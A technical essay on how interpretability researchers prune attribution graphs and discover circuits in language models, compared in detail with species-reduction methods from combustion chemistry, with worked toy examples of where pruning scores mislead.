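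The method still requires manual inspection to find which competing positions matter, because a head's final attention to one position depends on its scores for all the others. To keep track of the heads, Kamath and colleagues also replaced transcoders, which approximate the MLPs, with sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct the residual stream at each layer. This makes attributions through the MLPs nonlinear, so they may hold only very close to the prompt.

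Other work handles attention differently. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs for Qwen3-1.7B in which a second kind of trained unit replaces attention. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space in which queries and keys interact into a few interpretable parts. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 further to make its attention sparse. Explaining 90% of the attribution along an edge then took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions. The resulting graph is easier to read, but it describes the retrained model rather than the original.

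### Features that stay off

A feature can matter because something kept it off. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and answerable questions suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model invents an answer about someone it barely knows, a researcher needs to know what switched the "can't answer" features off. An attribution graph doesn't show this because it has nodes only for active features. A reaction network, by contrast, lists a species even when its concentration is zero.

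In a constructed example, a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 0. The wording of a question contributes 3 to its input, and a "known person" feature contributes −5. The total is −2, so "can't answer" stays off and has no node in the graph. Without that node, the −5 doesn't count toward the influence score of "known person". If "known person" has no other effect, its score is zero and any pruning rule based on influence will delete it. Yet removing it from the model would raise the total to 3 and switch "can't answer" on.

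Researchers can add an inactive feature to the graph if they already suspect it matters, but the replacement model has tens of millions of features. Ameisen and colleagues narrowed the search by pairing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looking only at features active in at least one prompt of each pair. They also suggest searching for features that a single ablation would turn on. Both approaches cover only the comparisons or ablations that someone tries, so this gap remains wider than the one for attention.

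### The right activations by the wrong steps

Even if the features reconstruct the model's values perfectly, they may compute them differently from the model. Cross-layer transcoders are prone to one version of this error. In the "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" example, the cross-layer graph collapses a chain of Copenhagen features. In the per-layer graph, those features also activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforce each other through later layers. If the same interaction occurs in the model, the cross-layer graph leaves out real steps. Where per-layer features only repeat the same information, the shorter graph is a fair summary and avoids the risk that one missing feature breaks the chain.

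*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows the problem in a toy network with a known mechanism. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d) in two steps, and the second layer uses the first layer's results. A cross-layer transcoder learned to produce both layers' outputs directly from the original inputs, so the explanation left out the second step.

The training penalty encourages such shortcuts. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, the penalty on an active feature depends on the combined length of all its output vectors. A feature that writes equally strongly to four layers therefore incurs at most twice the penalty of one that writes to a single layer, whereas four separate features would incur four times the penalty. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* offers preliminary evidence from two real language models that the more a feature relied on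 writing to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron in the model.

Per-layer transcoders can also go wrong. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained a transcoder to imitate a layer that takes the absolute value of each number in a list. The natural solution uses two features per number, one for positive values and one for negative. Olah then made 5% of the training data a single repeated list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder memorised this list with a single feature, because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for three. The original layer processes the list like any other input.

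Raising the first number slightly changes only the first output in the original layer, but it changes the first three through the memorised feature. Olah therefore added a penalty for differences between the two Jacobians, the tables of how much each output responds to a small change in each input. This removed the memorised feature, though some other features remained slightly distorted. Olah calls the result very preliminary and doubts that matching the Jacobians perfectly would be desirable in a real model, where neurons serve several features at once.

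In real models, a transcoder's Jacobian can differ greatly from that of the MLP it replaces. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found a similarity of about 0.3 between the two for one layer of Gemma 3 4B, on a scale where 1 means they have the same pattern. Features that closely resemble single neurons accounted for nearly all of this similarity, and the other features alone reached only about 0.05. Many features also failed to reappear when training started from a different random seed. In a transcoder with a million features, only about 22,000 had a close match in the second run. Some nodes in an attribution graph may therefore reflect the transcoder's training run more than the model.

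### How the two models respond to the same change

Ameisen and colleagues directly measured the replacement error under intervention by making the same change inside the original model and the patched copy, then comparing the effects at each later layer. One layer after the change, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The normalised squared error was about 0.4. A cosine of 0.8 would leave an error of 1 − 0.8², or 0.36, even with the sizes matched as well as possible, so most of the error at this layer is probably in the effect's direction rather than its size.

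After that, the errors compound. Agreement on direction declines gradually, but the size of the effect can become badly wrong, possibly because the patched copy holds the normalisation factors fixed. Per-layer transcoders matched direction about as well. Their squared error was lower after one layer, but in the largest versions it then grew slightly faster. Since attention was fixed in both the model and the copy, these figures exclude any error from changes in attention.

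Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better, but their responses to perturbation were slightly less accurate in direction and worse in size. A lower reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that a graph will predict interventions correctly. For a claim about effects many layers away, the replacement error may be the largest term in the bound, and keeping more nodes during pruning would not reduce it.

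## How circuit analysis chooses what to drop

The dropping error, the second term in the bound, depends on which nodes and edges a researcher deletes from the unpruned graph. Researchers usually prune attribution graphs with a routine from Ameisen and colleagues.

### The standard pruning routine

The routine ranks nodes by the influence scores in B, which also underlie the completeness and replacement scores and ignore the signs of the edges. Most graphs include several candidate next tokens, so a node's score is an average over them, weighted by the probability p(o) that the model gives to each output o:

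influence(v) = Σ p(o) B(o,v), over all outputs o

Pruning then takes two steps:

1. Sort the nodes by influence, highest first. Keep them for as long as their running total stays within 80% of the sum over all nodes.
2. Rescale the edges of the smaller graph and recompute the scores. Give each edge from s to t the score Â(t,s) × influence(t), where an output's influence is its probability. Keep the highest-scoring edges until they make up 98% of the total.

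The 80% is a share of the influence summed over all nodes, not a share of the output. A node's influence is the chance that the backward random walk passes through it, so the sum is the average number of steps in the walk. If a token's effect reaches the output through three features, the sum counts that effect four times, once for the token and once for each feature. Ameisen and colleagues describe the threshold as only a very rough guide to how much influence survives.

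One example compares the effects of different thresholds on a single graph, for a prompt in which the model completes the acronym of the made-up International Advanced Security Group. Deleted nodes count as errors in the completeness scores.

| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

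Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 137 lowers completeness by 0.04. Cutting it from 55 to 27 lowers completeness by 0.12, about ten times as much per deleted node. The loss per node rises steadily, so the table shows no obvious place to stop. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of thresholds "arbitrary" and say they set the thresholds by hand, to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to interpret. For long prompts, they have a version that builds the graph outward from the most influential nodes and stops at a preset number of nodes, which also has to be chosen.

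According to Neuronpedia, several groups have since re-implemented the method. The node threshold has stayed at 0.8, while the edge threshold varies more. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source library that lets users set both, with a worked example that uses 0.8 for nodes and 0.95 for edges. The PyPI package page for version 0.5.0, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, comes from a copy of the original code and still lists 0.8 and 0.98 as the defaults. An example request in a copy of Neuronpedia's code uses 0.8 and 0.85.

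Other settings shape the graph before pruning starts. By default, the library traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if fewer make up 95% of the probability. The package page gives a default limit of 7,500 feature nodes. Hanna and colleagues also let users trace back from the difference between two logits, as in the name-completion task. This can change which nodes pruning keeps at the same threshold. A feature that adds 3 to the logits of both names may rank high under the default target, but its edge to the difference is zero.

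### Contributions that cancel

Taking absolute values means that the ranking cannot distinguish a feature that pushes the output up from one that pushes it down. In a constructed graph, one input feeds four features, A, B, C and D, and nothing else feeds them. Their edges to the output are +5, −5, +4 and +4, so the output is 8. Without signs, the edges sum to 18, and the routine ranks the nodes like this:

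| Node | Edge to output | Influence | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | none | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| A | +5 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| B | −5 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| C | +4 | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| D | +4 | 0.22 | 1.00 |

The 80% rule keeps the input, A, and B. But A and B cancel each other, so the remaining edges into the output sum to 0. The rule deletes C and D, which would have given exactly 8 by themselves.

This problem is hard to detect from the usual scores. With C and D counted as errors, the completeness score is 0.71, about the same as that of the real acronym graph at the default threshold. The second step then rescales the edges, so A and B each appear to supply half of the output's input. If the diagram shows signs, readers can see that A and B oppose each other, but they still can't tell that 8 is missing.

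The ranking correctly orders the features by their individual effects. Deleting A alone changes the output by 5, while deleting C alone changes it by 4. But the features with the largest individual effects don't necessarily add up to roughly the whole output. Although keeping only C and D gives the right output, the graph no longer shows that switching off B would raise the output to 13.

Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as a simpler alternative to taking absolute values. In this graph, that gives B no influence. The routine then keeps only the input and A, for a total of 5, while a looser threshold that kept every positive feature would give 13. No threshold recovers the 8, because the rule always deletes B, the only feature that lowers the output.

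This result depends partly on whether the rule keeps the node that takes the running total past 80%. The published pseudocode stops before that node, but the wording on the package page suggests that it may stay. If it does, C would survive, and perhaps D as well because the two are tied, so the total would be 4 or 8. The same problem still occurs with other numbers. Suppose A and B have edges of +10 and −10, and eight small features add 1 each. The output is still 8, and the running total is 0.68 after A and 0.86 after B. A rule that keeps the node crossing 80% stops after B, leaving only A and B, which cancel to 0.

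How much harm this can do depends on how much of a node's input cancels. Let G be the sum of its incoming edges without signs and N the sum with signs. If pruning deletes edges that make up a share δ of G, the node's total changes by at most δG, which as a fraction of the true total is

δG / |N|

When all the edges have the same sign, G equals |N| and the relative error is at most δ. In the first constructed graph, δ is 8/18 and G/|N| is 18/8, so the bound and the actual error are both 100%. Reporting G/|N| for the output and the main features would show where unsigned scores are unreliable. The standard routine doesn't report this ratio, but the unpruned graph already contains the numbers needed to compute it. The bound applies only to a single node, with its input activations held fixed.

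### Searching for circuits by removal

Other methods choose what to keep by changing parts of the model and measuring the effect. They mostly work with attention heads and MLPs instead of trained features, and they look for one circuit that handles a whole set of examples. To delete an edge, they replace the value it carries with the one from a corrupted example, which is the original sentence with a small change that changes the correct answer. In the name-completion task, the corrupted sentence might contain other names.

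The best-known method for choosing which edges to drop is ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). It goes through the edges one at a time and deletes any whose removal changes the target quantity by less than a cut-off chosen by the user. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues objected in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) that this ignores how edges interact and how important they are relative to each other. ACDC is also slow because the number of steps grows with the number of edges, and CodeLlama-13B, a model that writes code, has 3.88 million edges at this level of detail.

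Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. If L measures performance on the task and e is what an edge carries, the score is

|(e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e|

Each edge's score is the change in L that a straight-line approximation predicts. Scoring all the edges takes two forward passes through the model and one backward pass, however many edges there are. The user then keeps the k edges with the highest scores, where k is a free choice. The approximation can be poor when the effect of changing an edge isn't proportional to the size of the change. Each score also assumes that all the other edges stay.

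Bhaskar and colleagues let training make the selection instead. Each edge from component j to component i gets a mask z between 0 and 1, and component i receives

Σ [z(j→i) y(j) + (1 − z(j→i)) ỹ(j)], over all earlier components j

where y(j) is the output of component j on the real example and ỹ(j) its output on the corrupted one. Training adjusts the masks to keep the circuit's predictions close to the model's while pushing the number of open edges towards a target. Afterwards, every mask above a cut-off such as 0.5 becomes 1 and the rest become 0. Because all the masks change together, an edge's value can depend on which other edges remain.

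Edge Pruning, a method from Bhaskar and colleagues, was tested on a version of the name-completion task with many sentence templates. It found a circuit that was as faithful as the one from the next-best method but had 2.65 times fewer edges. In CodeLlama-13B, it found circuits with about 0.04% of the edges that matched the full model's performance on a logic task. Unlike earlier work, Bhaskar and colleagues tested their circuits on examples that they had not used to find them.

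Training still requires some hand-set numbers, including the target sparsity, which is the share of edges to delete. Runs tend to settle slightly below the target, so Bhaskar and colleagues advise setting it above 1, even though a value of 1 already means deleting every edge. High sparsity was also hard to reach with edge masks alone, so they added a second set of masks that can switch off whole nodes.

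In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) put masks on nodes of several sizes at the same time, from whole attention and MLP blocks down to single neurons. Each of the six kinds of node has its own penalty for staying in the circuit, ranging from 0.1 for an MLP block to 5.0 for a neuron inside one. Haider and colleagues chose these values by hand to balance detail and stability, and they report that the same values worked on all their tasks. The method finds which nodes a task needs but not which of them pass information to each other, so its circuits have no edges to compare with those of an attribution graph.

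Which circuit counts as more accurate can depend on the quantity being measured. When GPT-2 small chooses between "he" and "she" to match a name, the circuit Haider and colleagues found with masks almost exactly preserves the difference between the two logits, at 2.615 compared with 2.620 for the full model. The attribution patching circuit does slightly worse, at 2.564. But over all possible next tokens, its predictions are closer to the full model's, with a KL divergence of 0.15 compared with 0.49 for the masked circuit. It also keeps more attention heads, 106 compared with 37.

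A circuit can also preserve the target quantity while leaving out components that researchers believe are important to the computation. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) examines the S-inhibition heads, which steer attention away from the repeated name in a name-completion task. These heads work together, so each gets a low score by itself, and attribution patching with a strict cut-off failed to recover all of them. Gu and colleagues instead used attribution patching with a loose cut-off first, then trained masks on what remained. This kept four S-inhibition heads, two each in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0). It took 1,579 seconds, compared with 2,921 for mask training alone, and the resulting circuit was about as faithful. They had not yet optimised the first-stage cut-off, and they tested only this task on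 GPT-2 small.

Haider and colleagues' circuit for name completion contains none of the four S-inhibition heads. It keeps 21 of the model's 144 attention heads and none in layers 2 to 9, counting from 1. Yet the circuit's logit difference is 3.20, slightly above the full model's 3.18. One possible reason is that the method replaces the activations of deleted heads with activations from a corrupted sentence. If that sentence has different names but repeats a name in the same position, the S-inhibition heads may send nearly the same signal in both sentences, so swapping their activations changes little. In that case the heads would still contribute to the computation from outside the circuit, and their absence would only show that their signal does not depend on which names appear.

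### Why scoring one part at a time misjudges backups

Most of these methods fail on the earlier toy network, in which features A and B back each other up. With an input of 1, removing either feature alone changes nothing. A method that scores each feature against the full network would rate both as unimportant and delete both, which makes the output wrong. ACDC does slightly better because it measures each removal against whatever remains. It deletes whichever feature it tests first, then keeps the other because removing that one too would change the output. The resulting circuit contains only half of the mechanism, and the search order determines which half.

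In 2025, Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, generalised this into three types of connection, according to how a node's inputs combine:

- In an **AND gate**, the node has its effect only if every input is present.
- In an **OR gate**, any one input is enough.
- In an **ADDER gate**, each input adds something of its own.

The types of gate a method can find depend on whether it starts from the normal run or the corrupted one. Most methods use noising, which starts from the normal run and corrupts one edge at a time. Corrupting any input to an AND gate breaks it, so every edge into the gate looks essential, but corrupting one input to an OR gate has no effect. Denoising starts from the corrupted run and restores one edge at a time. Restoring a single input switches an OR gate on, while an AND gate stays off until all its inputs are restored. The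 inputs to an ADDER gate have an effect with either method.

Chen and colleagues compared three search methods, ACDC, trained masks and attribution patching, on AND, OR and ADDER gates. With noising, all three find complete AND and ADDER gates. ACDC and trained masks find only part of an OR gate, and attribution patching finds none of it, because the slope for each input is close to zero while the other inputs are active. With denoising, the methods find complete OR gates but not complete AND gates.

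A circuit can be faithful without being complete, partly because the smallest faithful circuit needs every input to the AND and ADDER gates but only one input to each OR gate. Any search that favors small circuits therefore tends to discard the other OR inputs, which serve as backups. Testing every combination of removals would find these backups, but the number of combinations grows too quickly for that to be practical.

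Chen and colleagues instead run both noising and denoising. They label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. They tested this on GPT-2 small with name completion and two other tasks, using all three search methods and circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. To test completeness, they removed each circuit from the model and measured how badly the model then performed. This is a weaker test than Wang and colleagues' comparison over every subset K, but a circuit that omits the backups should still fail it, because the backups stay in the model. Removing the combined circuits hurt performance more than removing circuits of the same size found by noising alone, and the combined circuits were about as faithful.

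The combined circuits also varied less between runs. Over 30 random seeds on name completion with 1,000 edges, circuits from trained masks with noising alone differed from each other by about 90 more edges on average than the combined circuits did. The gap was about 22 edges for ACDC and about 5 for attribution patching. This fits the explanation, since the methods that keep an arbitrary part of each OR gate can vary the most. When Chen and colleagues matched the gates to the known roles of the heads, the inputs to an OR gate almost always had the same role, as backups should, while the inputs to an AND gate usually had different roles.

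The labels are less reliable than the overall result. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, some ADDER edges will appear only in the larger circuit and be mislabeled as AND. Chen and colleagues therefore give both circuits about the same number of edges, which is an assumption. They also acknowledge that some gates don't fit the scheme. An XOR gate is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on, so changing a single input changes the output from either starting point. The rule would label its inputs ADDER, although they don't add.

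Influence pruning has a different weakness. It cannot keep a backup that activates only when something else fails, because that backup has no node in the graph. Backups that are active on the prompt can survive, since influence pruning scores an input by how much it supplies rather than by what would happen without it. In the toy network, A and B therefore get equal scores, and neither looks useless.

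The scores also cannot show whether a node needs all of its inputs. Suppose two edges of weight 1 lead into a feature. If the feature's threshold is 1.5, it needs both edges, so deleting one would switch it off. If the threshold is 0.5, one edge is enough, so deleting the other would only weaken the feature. Its inputs have the same edges, activations and influence scores in both cases. The threshold is part of the trained feature, so a researcher could look it up, but the influence formula does not use it.

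### Comparing several thresholds

If the thresholds are arbitrary, one response is to try several and see which edges survive. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, does this for attribution graphs. The method prunes one graph with several pairs of node and edge thresholds and gives each edge a stability score, which is the share of the B settings that keep it:

s(e) = (number of settings that keep e) / B

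CIRCUS assigns edges that every setting keeps (a score of 1) to the core, or consensus circuit. Edges kept by at least half the settings, but not all, are "contingent", and the rest are "noise" that an analyst should leave out. The idea comes from stability selection in statistics, where researchers repeat an analysis on random subsets of the data and keep the variables that reappear. Stability selection can guarantee a limit on false discoveries under certain assumptions, but CIRCUS lacks this guarantee because someone picks its settings by hand.

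Parekh tested it on short questions about capitals, arithmetic and trivia, using 50 prompts with Gemma-2-2B and 20 with Llama-3.2-1B, both small open models. In one analysis with three settings, only 2.5% of the edges kept by any setting (625 edges) were kept by all three, while 73% were kept by just one.

These figures largely reflect the design of the comparison rather than severe disagreement between settings. The three settings were nested, with node and edge thresholds of 0.6 and 0.95, 0.8 and 0.98, and 0.9 and 0.99, so each one kept everything that the stricter ones kept. The edges that survive all three are therefore those the strictest setting keeps, and the edges that survive fewer than half are those only the loosest keeps. The 2.5% means that the strictest setting keeps a fortieth as many edges as the loosest, which doesn't show that settings of similar strictness disagree.

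Parekh recognises the problem and also uses settings that cross, for example a strict node threshold with a loose edge threshold and the reverse, which give better evidence. With nine such settings, two pruned graphs shared on average about a third of the edges that either kept. The consensus differed from every individual setting on 42 of the 50 Gemma prompts and on all 20 Llama prompts. So the thresholds affect which edges survive as well as how many.

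The consensus circuits kept about 81% of the total absolute edge weight for Gemma and 89% for Llama. Parekh compared them with two alternatives of the same size, drawn from all the edges that any setting kept. With nine settings, the consensus beat the edges with the highest influence on 47 of the 50 Gemma prompts and randomly chosen edges on 37. With five settings, it beat random edges on only 20. For Llama, it beat random edges on all 20 prompts with either number of settings. An analyst who somehow knew the best single setting for each prompt would have done better than the consensus on 44 of the Gemma prompts.

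To test the consensus nodes' causal effect, Parekh used activation patching on 20 prompts, replacing the nodes' activations with those from a prompt with a different answer and measuring how far the output logits moved towards that answer. The average shift was 19.4. Patching the same number of random nodes gave 6.8, and patching nodes matched to the consensus nodes for influence gave 1.6. Patching every node that any setting had kept gave 34.2, so the consensus nodes accounted for 57% of the largest shift available. The difference between the consensus and matched nodes is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0004).

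This is good evidence that the consensus nodes affect the output. But the matched nodes had less effect than random ones, and they should have had more if influence is a good guide to importance. The test also patches whole nodes, so it doesn't show that the particular edges in the consensus carry the effect. A separate analysis compared edge stability with the approximate effect of ablation and found only a weak rank correlation of 0.29.

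Under the heading of faithfulness, the paper also reports a KL divergence of 0.001 for the consensus and 0.40 for the edges ranked by influence. Parekh calculates what share of a graph's influence goes to each candidate next token, then compares those shares before and after pruning. This doesn't compare the circuit's outputs with the model's, so a circuit could preserve the shares and still predict something else. The constructed graph with A, B, C and D has only one output, whose share is 100% however much a researcher prunes, so the divergence would be 0 even for a pruned graph whose edges sum to 0 instead of 8. A few prompts with very large values also pull up the 0.40 average, although the consensus did better on 17 of the 20 prompts.

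Trying several thresholds with CIRCUS adds only about 5% to the time needed to compute a graph. Parekh notes that the scores apply only to the chosen family of settings, and that larger models and more complex tasks might behave differently. The scores are also limited because every setting starts from the same graph and ranks nodes by the same unsigned influence. In the constructed graph, any threshold loose enough to keep C or D also keeps A and B, so A and B, which cancel, always look at least as stable as C and D, which produce the output.

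## How chemists choose which species to drop

Combustion chemists drop species much as interpretability researchers drop features. They score each species by how strongly the important parts of the network depend on it, then delete those that score below a cut-off. Their formulas resemble the influence score and share some of its weaknesses. But chemists then run the smaller network, measure its error, and adjust the cut-off until the error reaches a limit they set beforehand.

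### The directed relation graph

Lu and Law introduced the basic method, the directed relation graph (DRG), in *A directed relation graph method for mechanism reduction* (2005). It draws an arrow from each species to every species it depends on. The strength of the arrow from X to Y is the share of X's total production and consumption that comes from reactions involving Y:

r(X,Y) = [Σ |ν(X,i) ω(i)|, over reactions i that involve Y] / [Σ |ν(X,i) ω(i)|, over all reactions i]

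Here ω(i) is the net rate of reaction i, its forward rate minus its backward rate. The coefficient ν(X,i) is X's entry for reaction i in the stoichiometry matrix, and it is negative if the reaction uses X up.

The chemist chooses a cut-off and a few target species, such as the fuel, oxygen or a pollutant. The method erases every arrow weaker than the cut-off, then starts at the targets and follows the arrows that remain. It keeps each species it reaches and deletes the others, along with every reaction that involves a deleted species. Because reaction rates change as the fuel burns, the chemist repeats this for many moments and starting conditions, and keeps every species reached in at least one run.

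In the earlier A → B → C network, C is the target and all of it comes from B, so r(C,B) is 1. A turns into B about as fast as B turns into C, so r(B,A) is about 0.5. Any cut-off below 0.5 therefore keeps all three species, even though B never makes up more than 1% of the material. Lu and Law's method cut a model of burning ethylene from 70 species to 33 and from 463 reactions to 205.

### Error propagation

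DRG treats a path as being as strong as its weakest arrow, however long the path is. *Automatic Strategies to Model Transportation Fuel Surrogates* (Pepiot and Pitsch, 2008) gives an example in which this rule deletes the wrong species first. A target T depends on U with strength 0.05 and on W with strength 0.04, and U depends on V with strength 0.05. As the cut-off rises, DRG deletes W first, which causes an error of about 4% in T's production rate. Deleting V would cause an error of about 5% in U, but U accounts for only 5% of T, so the error in T should be nearer 0.25%.

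Their version, DRG with error propagation (DRGEP), therefore multiplies the strengths along each path and scores a species by its strongest path:

R(T,Y) = max of r(T,S₁) × r(S₁,S₂) × … × r(Sₙ,Y), over all paths from T to Y

V now scores 0.0025 and is the first to go.

Pepiot and Pitsch also changed the strength of a single arrow. If reactions involving Y make X and use it up at the same rate, deleting Y may hardly affect X, but DRG counts both contributions as if they added up. DRGEP uses the net contribution instead:

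r(X,Y) = |Σ ν(X,i) ω(i), over reactions i that involve Y| / max(P(X), C(X))

where P(X) and C(X) are the total rates at which reactions produce and consume X. The new denominator matters for chains of short-lived species. In such a chain, production and consumption of each intermediate are nearly equal, so DRG gives each step a strength of one half. Multiplying those strengths over ten intermediates gives about 0.001, and the fuel would look irrelevant to its own product. With the larger of production and consumption as the denominator, every step has a strength of 1.

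To check the scores, Pepiot and Pitsch removed species one at a time from a model of iso-octane, a component of petrol, and measured the error in the fuel's concentration. The errors matched the DRGEP scores roughly one for one, and the match was clearly worse when the scores were calculated without multiplying along paths. This is good evidence for the formula, though the test covered only one starting condition and one target, and removed only one species at a time.

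Ameisen and colleagues ran a similar check on influence scores. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in turn and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. A feature's influence score predicted the change better than its direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation did. For the effect of one feature on another, the rank correlation between influence and the effect of ablation was 0.72. Again, these tests removed one feature at a time, whereas pruning deletes most of the graph at once.

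### Path flux analysis

Sun and colleagues' *A path flux analysis method*, from 2010, keeps production and consumption apart. Let p(X,Y) be the rate at which reactions involving Y produce X, divided by max(P(X), C(X)), and let c(X,Y) be the same for consumption. The score adds the direct links to all the links that pass through one other species M:

r(X,Y) = p(X,Y) + c(X,Y) + Σ [p(X,M) p(M,Y) + c(X,M) c(M,Y)], over all other species M

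A species that produces and consumes X equally would have a direct score of 0 in DRGEP but a high score in path flux analysis. For the fuels n-heptane and n-decane, Sun and colleagues report smaller errors than with DRG, using the same number of species or far fewer. The extra paths take time to compute. The software company Ansys, in *Directed Relation Graph Method with Path Flux Analysis (DRGPFA)*, recommends the method only for networks of up to 800 species, since the running time typically grows with the square of the number of species. Gao, Yang and Sun, in *A Global Pathway Selection Method*, extend the analysis to connections of any length.

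### Comparing the formulas with influence scores

The chemists' scores and the influence score differ in four ways:

| Method | Strength of one link | Strength of one path | Several paths | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRG | Absolute contributions | Weakest link | Strongest path | Species above a cut-off |
| DRGEP | Net contribution | Product of links | Strongest path | Species above a cut-off |
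| Path flux analysis | Production and consumption separately | Product, up to two links | Sum | Species above a cut-off |
| Influence score | Absolute contributions | Product of links | Sum | Top nodes, up to a share of the total |

For a single link, the influence score and DRG use nearly the same formula, dividing an absolute contribution by the sum of all absolute contributions. But a reaction usually involves several species and counts towards the strength of X's link to each, so the links from X can add up to more than 1. Each edge in an attribution graph has only one source, so the scaled edges into a node add up to 1.

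Adding up every path, as the influence score does, can fail in a reaction network because of loops. In the chain of short-lived species, neighbouring species depend on each other with a strength of 1 in both directions, so a path could go back and forth between them forever without weakening, making the sum infinite. Taking only the strongest path avoids this, but it undervalues a species that acts through many weak paths. For example, a hypothetical species with ten paths of strength 0.03 scores 0.03, below a species with a single path of 0.05. Attribution graphs have no loops and many small edges, so adding the paths seems better for them.

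The type of cut-off also matters. If a hundred features each supply 1% of an output, a fixed cut-off of 2% deletes all of them, while a cumulative rule that keeps 80% of the total keeps 80 of them. The cumulative rule is safer here, but whether it keeps a given feature depends on how many others are in the graph.

When there are several targets, the influence score averages over the candidate outputs, weighted by their probabilities. DRGEP instead takes the highest score over all targets, moments and starting conditions. It first scales down each score if the target is hardly reacting at that moment, because even a tiny contribution can be a large share of a near-zero total. DRGEP therefore keeps a species that is essential only briefly, whereas the influence score is low for a feature that matters only to an unlikely output.

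### The cancelling features again

None of these formulas solves the problem shown by the earlier constructed graph, in which features A, B, C and D have edges of +5, −5, +4 and +4 to an output of 8. If the edges are treated as rates at which four species produce or consume a target, DRG gives the same values as the influence score, 0.28 for A and B and 0.22 for C and D. In DRGEP, production is 13 and consumption is 5, so A and B score 5/13, or 0.38, and C and D score 4/13, or 0.31. Path flux analysis gives the same scores as DRGEP for these direct links. A DRGEP cut-off of 0.35 would therefore keep A and B, whose contributions sum to 0, and delete C and D, whose contributions sum to the full output of 8.

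DRGEP does take signs into account, but only among reactions that share a species. A and B are different species, so their contributions never meet in the same sum. Pepiot and Pitsch have a partial remedy, which is to score each candidate together with the set S of species already removed:

r(X,Y,S) = |Σ ν(X,i) ω(i), over reactions i that involve Y or a species in S| / max(P(X), C(X))

In the constructed graph, C and D start with the lowest scores, so suppose the method removes C first. Removing B as well then scores |4 − 5|/13, or 0.08, compared with 0.62 for D and 0.69 for A. The method therefore removes B next, leaving A and D with a total of 9, which is much closer to 8 than 0 is. Removing A and B would have given exactly 8, but the method can't find that pair once it has removed C.

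Group scores also need frequent updating. If the routine removed both C and D before recalculating, it would repeat the original mistake. In a test on iso-octane, Pepiot and Pitsch recalculated after every 50 removals. They also checked for species that could no longer be produced or could no longer be consumed, since material can pile up in a species that nothing consumes. The error in the final amount of carbon monoxide stayed extremely small with both measures, but quickly reached a few percent and kept rising without them. The test did not separate the effects of the two measures.

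### Running the smaller network

Niemeyer, Sung and Raju (2010), in *Skeletal mechanism generation for surrogate fuels using directed relation graph*, describe a routine that chooses the cut-off automatically. Their target quantity is the ignition delay, the time a hot mixture of fuel and air takes to ignite. This is not the same as the target species, which only tell the graph search where to start. The routine works as follows:

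1. Simulate ignition with the detailed mechanism for a range of starting conditions. Record the ignition delays and the reaction rates along the way.
2. Calculate the DRGEP scores from those rates and delete every species below a low cut-off, such as 0.01.
3. Run the skeletal mechanism from the same starting conditions and find its largest relative error in ignition delay.
4. If the error is below the limit, raise the cut-off. If the first skeletal mechanism already exceeds the limit, lower it. Repeat until the error reaches the limit.

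In symbols, with τ for the ignition delay and k for a starting condition, the error is

δ = max |τ_full(k) − τ_skeletal(k)| / τ_full(k), over all k

Together with the limit, this is all the information needed for an error claim. Chemists use the scores only to pick candidate species for deletion, then use the simulation to judge whether the result is acceptable.

Suppose someone used the same routine on the constructed graph with an error limit of 10%. A cut-off of 0.35 gives an output of 0 instead of 8, an error of 100%, so the routine would reject it. Any cut-off below 0.31 keeps all four features and has no error. The routine would never find C and D, the smallest set that gives the right output, but it also could not accept the pair that cancels.

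Simplifying a real attribution graph would take more work. The researcher would have to recalculate each remaining feature from its remaining inputs, applying its threshold, and choose whether to compare the result with the unpruned graph or with the language model. Matching the unpruned graph would limit only the error from dropping features. The researcher would also have to repeat this work for each new prompt.

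Not all chemical software includes this loop. *RePlaChem* (Nikolaou, Morais and colleagues, 2025) uses DRGEP to reduce networks for plasmas, which are gases containing charged particles. The user sets the cut-off for each target, and the library returns a skeletal mechanism and a ranking of species, but the user has to check the error.

### Removing borderline species one at a time

A low DRGEP score is a reliable sign that a species is unimportant, but a middling score says less. Niemeyer and colleagues therefore add a stage of sensitivity analysis. They automatically keep species with scores above a second, higher cut-off, for instance 0.2 to 0.4. The species between the two cut-offs are in "limbo". The routine removes each limbo species alone, runs the simulations again, and calculates

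δ(Y) = |error without Y − error of the DRGEP mechanism|

The method keeps any species whose removal alone pushes the error over the limit. It then permanently removes the others one at a time, starting with the smallest δ(Y), the absolute change in error when species Y is removed, and checks the total error after each removal. Because δ(Y) is an absolute value, a species whose removal greatly reduces the error is also removed late. Such a reduction may only mean that one error has cancelled another.

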